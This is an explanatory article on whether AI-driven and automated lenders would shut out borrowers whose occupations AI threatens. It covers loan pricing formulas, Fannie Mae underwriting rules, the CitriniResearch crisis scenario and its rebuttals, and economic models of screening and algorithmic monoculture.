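# Exclusion of people from credit markets run by automated lenders

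## How lenders decide, and what it means to be shut out of credit

Most lending to people depends on a forecast of their income. A bank that makes a mortgage or a car loan expects to be repaid from the borrower's future wages, and it sets the size and price of the loan accordingly. If artificial intelligence (AI) took over much of the paid work that people now do, many of those forecasts would get worse. Some lenders have become automated lenders, which means that software approves, prices, limits or withdraws credit, and people at most set policy. Would these lenders stop lending to people whose work is disappearing, and on what terms could some of those people still borrow?

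Suppose a claims handler at an American insurance company applies for a thirty-year mortgage. She has never missed a payment and has saved a deposit. Her employer and its competitors have begun to pass claims to AI systems, but she still has her job and full salary. Her record suggests she is a safe borrower, but a lender that looked ten years ahead might doubt that she is.

Current mortgage rules tend to give more weight to a borrower's record than to forecasts. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company, buys home loans from lenders, so its rules influence their decisions. Its *General Income Information* (2026) requires a lender to have reason to expect the borrower's income to continue. If a salary has a documented history and no end date, the lender may assume that it will continue "unless there is information to the contrary". If the income has an end date, the lender must document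 that it should last at least three years from the start of the loan. A lender that learns of a coming pay cut must use the lower figure. A redundancy notice would surely count as information to the contrary, but it is much less clear whether a forecast about a whole occupation would.

Fannie Mae also runs Desktop Underwriter (DU), a program that does much of the underwriting, or judging whether an applicant will repay and on what terms to lend. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists what goes into the program's recommendation: the applicant's payment history and existing debts, the deposit, the savings left afterwards, the share of income that debt will absorb, whether income varies, and several features of the loan and the property. The list does not include occupation, so it also leaves out AI exposure, meaning how far AI can do or change an occupation's tasks (which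 does not by itself mean that anyone loses a job). These criteria therefore do not distinguish the claims handler from an otherwise similar colleague whose work no machine can do.

### What a loan is priced on

A lender that did want to take her prospects into account would start with her default probability, its estimate of the chance that she will not repay as agreed. It would also need to know what it could recover if she defaulted and what it pays for the money it lends. For a loan of one dollar that falls due after one period, these quantities fix the break-even rate, the interest rate at which expected repayments just cover the cost of funds:

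(1 − p)(1 + r) + pR = 1 + c

Here p is the default probability, r the interest rate, R the amount the lender recovers per dollar lent if the borrower defaults, and c the lender's cost of funds. The left side is what the lender expects to receive, and the right side is what it owes its depositors and investors. Solving for the rate gives r = (1 + c − pR)/(1 − p) − 1. The figures below assume c is 5%.

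| Default probability | Break-even rate if the lender recovers nothing | Break-even rate if it recovers 80 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 10.5% | about 6.3% |
| 20% | 31.25% | 11.25% |
| 40% | 75% | about 21.7% |

The rate rises faster than the risk of default. If the lender recovers nothing when a borrower defaults, raising the chance of default from 5% to 20% adds about 21 percentage points to the rate, and raising it from 20% to 40% adds almost 44 more. This is because the borrowers who repay have to cover the losses on those who do not, and fewer borrowers repay as p rises.

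Collateral, the property that a lender may take if the borrower defaults, raises R. It is the main reason a mortgage costs less than a credit card. But it is less reliable than it appears in the right-hand column. If many people in one town lost the same kind of work, house prices there could fall just as defaults rose. If R fell from 80 cents to 50 while p stayed at 20%, the break-even rate would rise from 11.25% to 18.75%.

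Most lenders need to do better than break even, because they could put their money elsewhere. The required return is the least a lender must expect to earn on a loan given those alternatives, and it replaces c in the formula. With a required return of 10%, a borrower with a 20% default probability and no collateral has to pay 37.5% interest. Upstart, a company whose models assess applicants for more than 100 American banks and credit unions, sets a target return for each batch of loans when it makes them. In a correction to its accounts for the second quarter of 2026, it disclosed that several batches of personal loans from 2023 and 2024 would probably miss their targets. Loans that miss their target can still make money, but investors whose returns repeatedly fall short have a reason to lend to someone else.

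The formula ignores the cost of running a lender. It also treats p as fixed, although a higher rate means higher payments, which may push a borrower into default. Finally, it covers only one period, while a thirty-year mortgage spans many. Automation would raise the claims handler's default probability mostly in the later periods, for which a clean record is least useful for predicting default.

Income also affects how much the lender will lend. Suppose the claims handler earns $6,000 a month and her debt payments, with the new mortgage, would come to $2,100. Her debt-to-income ratio is then 35%. If she had to take a job at $3,500 a month, the same payments would take 60% of her pay, and she would have to reduce them to $1,225 to get back to 35%. According to Fannie Mae, a high ratio hurts an application most in Desktop Underwriter when the application has other high-risk features.

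### Rationing and exclusion

Worse prospects could affect her in four ways. She might pay more. On the table's figures for a loan with good collateral, a rise in default probability from 5% to 20% would increase the first year's interest on $250,000 from about $16,000 to about $28,000. She might get a smaller loan and buy a cheaper flat. Every lender might refuse her, which is a much stronger claim than that one lender did. Or she might lose credit she already has, if her bank cut her card limit at the first sign of trouble, perhaps just as she began to need it.

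American law uses one term, "adverse action", for several kinds of decision against a borrower or applicant. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), written by model-risk specialists at Wells Fargo, explains that the term can cover a refusal to lend on substantially the terms or in the amount requested, the closing of an account, a change in its terms for the worse, or a refusal to raise a limit. A count of adverse actions would therefore be a poor measure of how many people had lost access to credit altogether.

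One change to a model can also produce several of these outcomes at once. Barchart's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upstart's Q3 Earnings Call* reports that in the third quarter of 2025 Upstart's models responded to signs about the wider economy by "moderately reducing approvals and increasing interest rates", in the words of the company's chief executive, David Girouard. So some applicants paid more and others got no loan from Upstart, without any change in their own records. Nobody outside the company can easily tell whether the applicants it turned down found a loan elsewhere.

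A lender may refuse people who are willing to pay a higher rate, partly because of adverse selection. Raising the rate can worsen the pool of borrowers, because those who know they are risky accept terms that safer ones refuse. Suppose half the borrowers in a pool have a 5% probability of default and the other half 20%. The lender cannot tell them apart, pays 5% interest on its own funds, and recovers nothing when a borrower defaults. The average default probability is 12.5%, so the lender must charge 20% to break even. That is less than the 31.25% it would need to charge the risky half alone, but nearly double what it would need to charge the safe half. If the safe borrowers leave, the lender loses money at 20% because only the risky ones remain.

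A lender in that position may prefer to hold its rate down and turn away some applicants who would pay the going rate and who look the same to the lender as those it accepts. Economists call this credit rationing. Exclusion, by contrast, means that no lender will serve an identifiable group at any rate, or that lenders will do so only on terms that make a loan useless. For example, a group offered mortgages only at 75% interest is excluded, because hardly anyone who could afford such a loan would need it.

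The difference between rationing and exclusion matters because better information could easily reduce the first while increasing the second. A rationed applicant has had bad luck, and another lender may well accept the same application tomorrow. More data would help many such people by letting lenders pick out the safe borrowers among applicants who used to look alike. Lenders could also use the same data to identify applicants who work in shrinking occupations. Every lender would then refuse those people, for a reason they could do little about.

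### From scorecards to software agents

Lenders began to automate underwriting long before the current generation of AI. The first widely used tool was the scorecard, which gives an applicant points for facts such as the length of a credit history or the number of late payments, and compares the total with a pass mark. By 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued guidance to its examiners on credit scoring models. Mortgage companies have used the automated underwriting programs Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector for decades, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association's *Examining Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Mortgage Through the Lens of Federal Law*.

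Machine-learned models came next. A lender uses software to find the combination of facts in past customers' records that best predicts default. Nair and colleagues describe a simple decision rule in which the lender approves applicants whose predicted default probability is at or below a chosen threshold and declines the rest, although in practice a person guided by the model may make the decision. A lender could set the threshold using the break-even formula. If it will not charge more than 36%, pays 5% for its funds and recovers nothing after default, it has to refuse anyone whose default probability is above roughly 23%.

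Machine learning changes how the facts combine. A simple scorecard adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each fact, but in a more complex model the effect of one fact may depend on another, so that heavy debt counts for more when savings are low. This can improve the prediction, but it makes a refusal harder to explain, and American lenders must give reasons. To explain a refusal, Nair and colleagues compare the applicant with one the model would accept, and divide the gap in predicted risk among the facts on which the two differ. If these were debt and savings, for example, they would measure the effect of changing debt at each applicant's level of savings and average the two results.

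Lending models can now use cash-flow data, meaning bank-account and payroll records that show income and spending as they happen. These data are most useful for thin-file borrowers, who have too little credit history for a conventional score to be informative. They could also change when underwriting happens. *Agentic Credit Helps Banks See Stability Behind Uneven Income*, an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, predicts that lenders will move from a single assessment at the start of a loan to continuous assessment. The article presents this as good news for people with irregular pay, and for many of them it may be. But a lender that checks payroll deposits every week would also notice very early that the claims handler's hours had begun to shrink. Fannie Mae has so far used cash-flow data only to help applicants. If a lender supplies twelve months of bank records, Fannie Mae's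 Desktop Underwriter can count a good cash-flow history in the applicant's favour, and there is no penalty for a poor one.

The most recent step is the software agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps with little supervision. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that First Internet Bank of Indiana used agents to cut compliance reviews for government-backed small-business loans from between eight and ten hours to under one. Equifax's *How AI and Real-Time Data are Reshaping Small Business Lending* (2026) reports that credit checks that once took a person four to eight hours now take about eight minutes, though Equifax has a commercial interest because it sells the data that such agents use. In both cases, the time is saved on the checks that surround a loan decision, which is different from handing the decision itself to software.

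### What people still decide

At the end of 2026, software's role in the lending decision depends on the kind of loan. Automation has gone furthest in consumer loans like those Upstart arranges. In February, Upstart (2026) said that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". A borrower can therefore probably get such a loan without any Upstart employee looking at the application, though staff at its partner banks may still be involved.

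Software may soon be able to handle nearly every stage of a mortgage, according to a June 2026 white paper from the Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's trade body. But HousingWire's *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* explains that federal disclosure rules require the lender to name an individual loan officer and give that person's licensing number, which the association takes to mean that every loan needs a human originator. The association recommends that the originator be available to the borrower and take part in "some level of oversight", which is much less than making the decision. Lenders can also still underwrite by hand, and Fannie Mae's *Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) sets out what they should weigh when they do.

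In business lending, software more often supports a human decision. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks now let AI score borrowers and draft the memos that loan committees read, often without having updated their own rules. In the same article, Equifax says that people must keep "ultimate authority" over approvals and predicts that AI models will handle most loan decisions in future.

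Regulators have mostly been gathering information. Examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks where they use AI in lending, who has authority to intervene and whether they can switch a system off, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried by The Daily Record, *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The formal guidance is thin. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the other federal bank regulators in April, withdrew the 1997 document on credit scoring, excluded generative and agentic AI, and said regulators would not criticise banks for failing to comply. In the spring the OCC still wrote that banks "may consider expanding" their use of such systems for "material financial decisions", in a passage quoted by the law firm Goodwin in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

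Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) required its lenders, from August, to have written AI policies with a named owner who reviews them every year, and to hold their vendors to the same standard. As issued in April, it did not require a person to approve each loan. People still choose the thresholds, target returns and data, and handle the exceptions, but for a growing number of applicants no person considers their individual case.

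There are four main views on what would happen to borrowers like the claims handler. Some people expect falling income prospects to shut them out of credit. Others think better prediction would let more people borrow. A third group fears that automated lenders would repeat redlining, the practice of refusing or restricting credit to whole neighbourhoods, historically those where Black Americans and immigrants lived. A fourth group thinks lost income would be the real problem and lost credit mostly a symptom of it. These groups disagree about whether lenders can always charge a higher rate instead of refusing a loan, whether they act on poor prospects before income falls, whether automated underwriting has so far approved more people or fewer, and whether law or public lending would keep credit available.

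## The view that falling income prospects would shut people out

People who expect exclusion start from the income forecast behind almost every personal loan. Their strongest case is a chain of five claims:

1. A loan to a person is mostly a claim on that person's future income, so lenders offer less when they expect less income.
2. AI lowers many people's incomes at about the same time, and those incomes do not recover.
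3. Automated lenders see this coming and refuse borrowers who have not yet missed a payment.
4. Investors can earn more by financing AI than by lending to people.
5. As credit dries up, people spend less and house prices fall, which makes the remaining loans riskier and leads lenders to withdraw further.

The only part of this view that describes current lending is that lenders consider future income, and even then collateral can make up for some doubt about a borrower's wages. The claim that AI will permanently lower many incomes is a forecast. The view also assumes that lenders would refuse people before their incomes fall, though the criteria in Fannie Mae's underwriting program leave out occupation. There is some evidence that AI companies' borrowing raises interest rates, but much less that it draws money away from households. A spiral of tighter credit and falling house prices is plausible,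 and something like it happened in 2008, but nobody has observed one that began with AI.

Lenders face much more risk if their borrowers' incomes tend to fall together. Suppose a lender has made 1,000 loans, each with a 5% probability of default. If the borrowers lose their jobs for unrelated reasons, about 50 will default, and more than 70 defaults would be unusual. Now suppose that all 1,000 borrowers are claims handlers, and that there is a 5% chance that AI replaces the whole occupation and they all default. Each borrower's default probability is still 5%, but the lender will lose either nothing or much of what it lent. A cautious lender would charge extra for that risk or limit how many claims handlers it lent to.

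Permanent income losses that lenders could foresee would be enough to shut some people out of credit. Falling house prices and competition from AI investment would also harm people whose jobs were safe.

### A crisis that starts with good loans

The most detailed account of how falling income prospects might shut people out of credit is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published in February 2026 by CitriniResearch, an investment research firm in New York. It is written as an imaginary memo from June 2028, and the firm called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their October 2026 peak.

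This view starts with firms replacing office workers with AI and spending part of the savings on more AI. In one example, a company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million a year and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall, so it can keep buying AI even when its sales are weak. The workers who lose their jobs end up in worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now earns $45,000 driving for Uber. If debt payments took 35% of her old salary, they would take 140% of her new income.

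Many of these workers are prime borrowers, the people lenders consider safest. They have credit scores of about 780 and made 20% down payments on their homes, and lenders checked their incomes. The memo puts the American mortgage market at $13 trillion and treats office workers' incomes as its foundation. Unlike the loans of 2008, which were bad from the start, these were "good on day one", and the borrowers' prospects changed afterwards.

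At first the households keep paying their mortgages by running up card debt, borrowing against their homes and emptying retirement accounts. Then missed payments begin to rise in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin. By June 2028 house prices are down 11% from a year earlier in San Francisco, 9% in Seattle and 8% in Austin, partly because potential buyers have lost income too. Missed payments are still well below their 2008 levels when the memo ends.

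Price falls of that size would not cost most lenders to prime borrowers much. Someone who put 20% down on a $500,000 house would owe at most $400,000. After an 11% fall the house would be worth $445,000, so she could sell it and repay the loan unless selling costs were very high. A buyer who had put down only 5% could owe $475,000 and be $30,000 short. Prices would have to fall by roughly a fifth for the spiral to threaten these lenders.

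CitriniResearch's scenario is mainly about existing loans going bad. It briefly mentions that banks tighten credit after their losses, but it does not discuss automated underwriting. The idea that software would identify borrowers whose incomes are at risk and refuse them early is an addition to its argument.

In a U.S. News article carried by WTOP, people who work in mortgages and property had mixed reactions. Nelya Calev, an estate agent in Washington State, thought lenders might ask people in threatened occupations for larger deposits. Jeffrey Taylor of Mphasis Digital Risk doubted that a rise in unemployment would change how lenders calculate debt-to-income ratios. Both could be right, and the existing calculation would still rule out someone whose income had fallen by three quarters. Michael Merritt of BOK Financial pointed out that lenders had helped homeowners through the 2008 crisis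 and the pandemic. Such help works best for people who expect to return to similar pay, so it would do less for the product manager who now drives for Uber.

### The reply from Citadel Securities

Two days after the memo appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). It argues that businesses adopt new technology slowly at first, then faster, and then slowly again, however quickly the technology improves. It cites survey data in which daily use of AI at work was "unexpectedly stable", and an 11% rise over the year in job advertisements for software engineers.

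That evidence dates from February 2026, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. But later figures for the whole labour market also support Citadel Securities' view. In the scenario, American job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026. The actual figure was 7.7 million, up from 7.5 million in September, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Fairly Sharp Sell-Off Thanks to Stocks and Data* (2026). CitriniResearch said that some of what it described would not happen, and the rest could still happen later than in the scenario.

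Citadel Securities also argues that the cost of computing would limit job losses. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use now. The extra demand would raise the price of computing, and firms would stop automating a task once a machine cost more than a person. How much protection this offers depends on the gap between the two costs. In the scenario, an AI agent does the $180,000 product manager's work for $200 a month. Her salary came to $15,000 a month, so the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before she was cheaper. Accepting lower pay might also save her job, but that pay would not cover the mortgage she took out on her old salary.

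The most important disagreement is about demand. CitriniResearch imagines output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Citadel Securities replies that this breaks the rules of accounting, because if total output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. Company profits stay in circulation because owners spend or reinvest them and governments tax them. For total demand to collapse, AI would have to replace nearly all labour while investment and government support both failed to fill the gap.

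This is a good objection to the idea of output that nobody buys, but it is less useful to a mortgage lender, because total income can rise while wages fall. Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. If AI raises output to 120 but cuts the workers' share to 40%, they receive 48. Wages have fallen by a fifth even though the economy has grown by a fifth and every accounting rule still holds. The extra profits might support the share price of the claims handler's employer, but they would not help her make her monthly payments.

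A milder version of this pattern has occurred before. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Allen believes the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. Americans have kept getting mortgages throughout that time, so stagnant wages evidently do not shut most people out of credit. Mass exclusion would require the wages of a large group to fall a long way.

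Citadel Securities accepts that labour's share of income could collapse if firms could replace nearly all workers cheaply, but it expects democratic governments to step in. It does not discuss mortgages or other household credit, but in that case borrowers' access to credit would depend heavily on whether public support arrived in time and whether lenders counted it as income.

### Competition for funds

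Investors who can earn a high return from AI may want a higher interest rate before they lend to anyone else. In the break-even formula, this would raise either the lender's cost of funds or its required return.

AI companies are borrowing a lot. The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, can no longer pay for all their data centres out of their own cash. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have borrowed about $500 billion since 2024. *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI-related borrowing worldwide will approach $570 billion in 2026.

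These companies also seem willing to pay almost any interest rate. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called much of their borrowing "almost yield-agnostic" because they expect such high returns from AI. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd...*, quotes this remark and explains how the borrowing could affect everyone else. According to the market strategist Ed Yardeni, investors have been so keen on AI companies' bonds that the companies pay only slightly more interest than the government does. But money invested in those bonds is not invested in government bonds, so the government has to offer a higher yield. Mortgage rates tend to follow the yield on ten-year government bonds, so home buyers pay more as well.

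The average rate on a thirty-year mortgage rose from 6.22% in early November 2025 to 7.18% a year later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 30-Year Mortgage Rate Falls for Third Week, Stays Above 2025* (2026). It was 7.21% on 3 December, as Liezel Once (2026) reports in *Mortgage rates hold at 7.21% as Fed decision looms next week*. The increase over the year to November adds about $160 to the monthly payment on a $250,000 loan, so a borrower who could afford only the old payment could borrow about $226,000 instead.

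AI is probably responsible for only part of the rise in yields. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, said in September that hyperscalers' borrowing "partly explains" it, along with a stronger economy and the war with Iran. Roytburg notes that most bond investors blame the federal deficit, which Warsh did not mention. According to Ma, the deficit was on track in August to reach $2 trillion for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, about three and a half times Morgan Stanley's figure for AI. The investment firm PIMCO attributes most of the rise to the war and to expectations that the Federal Reserve will raise rates further.

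There is also a theoretical objection. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) points out that AI companies do not draw on a fixed pool of savings, because banks create new deposits when they lend. But investors may be reluctant to hold ever more long-term debt at current prices. Thirty-year mortgages are long-term debt too, so borrowing by AI companies could still make them more expensive.

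More expensive mortgages are different from exclusion. Investors would abandon household lending for AI only if AI offered them a better deal. In early December the average mortgage rate was about two percentage points above the ten-year government yield, which was 5.09% according to Mortgage News Daily's *Slightly Weaker But Broadly Sideways*. Part of that gap covers the cost of running the loan and the risk of early repayment. Hyperscalers' bonds have begun to yield more, but only about as much as those of other companies with good credit ratings, so investors seem to have little reason to give up mortgages for them.

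Bond yields also fall in CitriniResearch's own scenario, which counts against this part of the case. As investors realise that households will spend less, the ten-year yield drops from 4.3% to 3.2% in four months. Something similar happened on a very small scale on 4 December 2026, when mortgage rates fell by 0.07 percentage points, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Moderately Lower After Jobs Data*. New figures had shown that American employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

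Competition for funds is therefore likely to be strongest while companies are building data centres and most people still have jobs. Frank Flight made a related point in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (2026), a week before his Citadel Securities rebuttal. He argued that AI investment, together with tariffs and lower immigration, made higher inflation more likely in the near term. If incomes later collapsed, interest rates would probably fall.

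Lower interest rates would not help borrowers whose incomes are threatened very much. Suppose the cost of funds fell from 5% to 3.9%, about as much as yields fall in the scenario, while a borrower's default probability rose from 5% to 20%. If the lender could recover 80 cents per dollar after a default, its break-even rate would still rise from 6.3% to 9.9%. So the argument that people would be excluded does not depend on the claim that AI companies would outbid households for money, and it is more consistent without that claim.

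### An economy that no longer needs workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on them. Labour receives about 60% of American output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI did the work, most of the money would stop going to workers. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households would lose buying power, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

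This could happen without a crash. In the milder version, people remain well off through investments or public payments while their share of the economy shrinks. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though total output grows.

The argument is about wages, investment and consumption, so its consequences for household credit must be inferred. It follows almost directly that if wages disappeared, loans made against wages would disappear too. People with property or shares could still borrow against those.

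It is less clear that lenders would abandon people who could still repay. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour AI-driven businesses because they can expand more easily than those that rely on human workers. But a bank can finance both a data centre and a mortgage if each earns more than the bank's cost of funds and capital rules leave room for both. A lender needs its borrowers to repay, whether or not they matter to the wider economy.

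The paper describes a close parallel to early refusal. It predicts that firms and individuals will stop investing in human skills once AI looks likely to take over the work, even before it does. A student lender could refuse to fund a course in claims handling for the same reason. In one simplified projection in the paper, however, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A lender that relied on past earnings would then judge its borrowers safest shortly before they stopped being able to pay, while one that relied on forecasts would have to turn away people whose pay was still rising.

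In CitriniResearch's scenario, house prices fall because office workers can no longer afford to buy. Prices might instead rise, at least in some places, if AI companies were competing with people for land. Existing owners would then have valuable collateral even if they had no wages. People who did not own a home would have less income and face higher prices.

Public payments might replace wages as the income that lenders lend against, but they would carry their own risk. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments would become less responsive to citizens once they no longer relied on citizens' taxes. A lender that shared this worry might accept a state benefit as income for a two-year car loan but doubt that it would last through a thirty-year mortgage.

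### How far incomes have fallen so far

American incomes had not generally collapsed by the end of 2026. In the last week of November, 181,000 people made new claims for unemployment benefit, the lowest weekly figure since 1969, according to Mortgage News Daily. *GAGI* (2026), a paper on measuring economic welfare, reports 54,836 announced job cuts attributed to AI in all of 2025. That was more than four times the 2024 total, but less than a third of the new claims made in that one November week.

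Counts of job cuts may miss the main effect, because employers can also shrink a workforce by hiring fewer people. *GAGI* cites research by Atkinson and Yamco, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% between November 2022 and December 2025, mainly because fewer newcomers found jobs.

This pattern would affect credit differently from the wave of defaults in the scenario. The claims handler keeps her job, and her mortgage application looks as good as ever. The graduate who would have joined her team never earns that salary, so he may never apply for a mortgage. Over time there would be fewer first-time buyers, but very little of this would appear in figures on refusals and missed payments, because someone who never applies can't be refused or miss a payment.

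Large falls in income may be many years away, but a thirty-year mortgage made in 2026 runs until 2056. If a lender expected AI to replace most claims handlers by 2045, it would still have about eleven years of payments to collect on a claims handler's mortgage after that.

Many borrowers move or refinance long before their mortgage ends, but a lender cannot count on that, especially if their incomes have fallen. A lender that expected trouble in 2045 might begin by offering fifteen-year loans, which borrowers would finish repaying in 2041. In early November the average rate on a fifteen-year mortgage was 6.57%, lower than the thirty-year rate, but the borrower has half as long to repay. The monthly payment that would repay a $250,000 loan over thirty years would repay only about $194,000 over fifteen.

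## The view that better prediction would let more people borrow

Better forecasts of who will repay could also help borrowers. Lenders turn away many applicants who would have repaid, because they cannot distinguish them from applicants who would default. Supporters of automated lending expect software to find these reliable borrowers and make it cheap to lend to them, and they expect competition between lenders to lower the price of loans.

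Suppose 100 people who are new to credit apply for a loan. Sixty have a 10% probability of default and forty have a 60% probability, but all the applications look alike. The average probability is 30%, so a lender that pays 5% for its funds and recovers nothing after a default has to charge 50% interest to break even. If it will not charge more than 36%, it refuses all 100. A lender that could tell the applicants apart could offer the sixty safer ones about 17%. It would still refuse the other forty, whose break-even rate is above 160%.

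*FinTech credit: a critical review of the empirical literature* (2020) concludes that new data and methods are particularly useful for assessing people with little credit history. In *Building Credit at Your Doorstep*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in which what people order through delivery apps helps to predict whether those with no credit history will repay. The 2020 review also reports that customers of technology-based lenders tend to have had limited access to finance and to be riskier than bank customers. This fits the idea that these lenders reach people whom banks neglect, but it also means they take on more risk.

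Automation can also make small loans worth offering. Checking a borrower carefully costs about as much for a small loan as for a large one. If the check costs $150, it adds 15 percentage points to the break-even interest rate on a one-year loan of $1,000, but only half a point on a loan of $30,000. If software does the check for $5, it adds only half a point to the rate on the small loan. *Big Tech, Fintech and the Future of Credit* (2020), a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, argues that banks avoid small firms because of these costs, and that large technology companies can solve the problem with information from their own platforms.

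According to the blog, such companies also rely less on collateral. They watch a firm's revenue, so their lending seems to react less to house prices than bank lending does. That could help borrowers in a housing crash like the one CitriniResearch imagined, but it would not help people whose wages had stopped.

### A market with three kinds of lender

Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025), in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, built a model of who gains when screening improves. In the model, good borrowers repay in full and bad ones default. Some borrowers of each type are harder to judge, or more "opaque", than others. Opaque borrowers include good ones with irregular paperwork and bad ones whose paperwork looks immaculate.

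Opacity, written ω, runs from 0 for the easiest borrowers to 1 for the hardest. Each lender buys a level of precision, α, which also runs from 0 to 1. It then judges borrowers correctly under these conditions:

- It recognises a good borrower if ω < β + α(1 − β).
- It recognises a bad borrower if ω < (1 − β) + αβ.

The number β is the same for all lenders and determines whether they mostly err by accepting bad borrowers or by refusing good ones. If β is one half, both limits become 0.5 + 0.5α. A lender with precision 0.2 then judges everyone correctly up to an opacity of 0.6, and a lender with precision 0.8 does so up to 0.9. Beyond its limit, a lender refuses every good borrower and accepts every bad one. A less precise lender therefore makes all the mistakes of a more precise one, as well as some others.

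Borrowers apply first wherever the rate is lowest. Anyone whom a lender refuses tries the next-lowest rate, and so on. Lenders enter the market until each of them earns the same required return, Π, after paying for its precision:

γ(1 + r) − 1 − C(α) = Π

Here γ is the share of the lender's money that goes to good borrowers, r is its interest rate, and C(α) is the cost of its precision per dollar lent. This is the break-even formula for a loan with no recovery after default, with the cost of screening added.

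Lenders fall into three groups. Low-rate lenders buy moderate precision and all charge the same rate. They lend to good borrowers who are easy to judge and to some opaque bad borrowers whom they mistake for good ones. The least precise of them choose first and take on opaque bad borrowers, which leaves a better pool for the more precise lenders that follow. When the most precise low-rate lender chooses, every remaining applicant who looks good to it is good.

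Specialist lenders pay for even more precise assessments of borrowers. They lend only to good borrowers whom the low-rate lenders failed to recognise, and they pass on the cost of finding them, so good borrowers who are harder to judge pay higher rates. If the required return is 5% and judging a borrower costs 10 cents per dollar lent, the rate is 15%.

Indiscriminate lenders spend nothing on judging borrowers and accept everyone at the highest rate in the market. Farboodi and colleagues compare them to loan sharks and high-rate credit cards. These lenders serve the good borrowers who are hardest to judge and bad borrowers whom other lenders have turned down. If 80% of their money goes to good borrowers and the required return is 5%, they must charge 31.25%. Specialists cannot charge more than that, so they will not spend more than 26.25 cents per dollar on judging anyone.

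Everyone in this model can borrow at some interest rate, so the model cannot represent people whom every lender refuses. However, a mortgage at 31.25% would be useless to most people.

### Why AI and shared data can have opposite effects

Farboodi and colleagues treat AI as a fall in the cost of highly precise screening, because they expect AI to help most with unconventional borrowers. New lenders enter and pick out some of the good borrowers who used to depend on indiscriminate lenders. The indiscriminate lenders have already raised their money and cannot quickly improve their screening, so they have to cut their interest rate to lend all the money out. As a result, even borrowers whom AI still cannot judge pay less.

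This last gain may be temporary, because the AI lenders have also removed good borrowers from the pool. Suppose the indiscriminate lenders had 80 good borrowers and 20 bad ones, and AI lenders took 40 of the good ones. A third of the remaining borrowers would be bad, and the break-even interest rate would rise from 31.25% to 57.5%. Established lenders might accept losses for a while, but some would eventually withdraw their money. Borrowers whom no software could assess might then pay more than before AI, while the good borrowers whom the software identified would keep their gain.

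Data sharing can have the opposite effect. Under open banking rules, customers can have their bank share their records with other lenders. Farboodi and colleagues assume that this mainly makes it cheaper to judge people who are already easy to judge. The result depends on how precise the new lenders become:

- If only very basic screening becomes cheaper, the new lenders take on many opaque bad borrowers by mistake. Fewer bad borrowers reach the indiscriminate lenders, which can then charge less.
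- If moderately precise screening becomes cheaper too, the new lenders mostly take good borrowers. More of the bad ones end up with the indiscriminate lenders, which have to charge more.

In the example with 80 good borrowers and 20 bad ones, adding ten bad borrowers would raise the break-even rate from 31.25% to about 44%. The good borrowers would pay more although nothing about them had changed. The draft's abstract mentions only this kind of harm, but its analysis shows that sharing can also help.

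The more pessimistic result also depends on whose data lenders share. Some borrowers with little credit history have years of regular pay and rent in their bank records. For them, open banking might work more like AI does in the model, by letting lenders recognise people who were previously hard to judge.

In October 2026, Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat published *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies*, which appears to develop their 2025 model and keeps its three groups of lenders. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs*, cheaper screening of opaque borrowers still helps them, while data sharing can help or hurt the people who pay most. The October paper focuses more on what happens when lenders make the same mistakes.

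### When every lender makes the same mistake

Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model and the same data, all five will refuse 10,000 in 100,000, even though each lender is as accurate as before.

The main objection to the idea that better prediction would widen access is that many lenders may rely on the same algorithm, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. A model can be right more often than a loan officer and still do more harm when it is wrong. An applicant whom one loan officer misjudged could try another bank, but that may not help if both banks use the same model.

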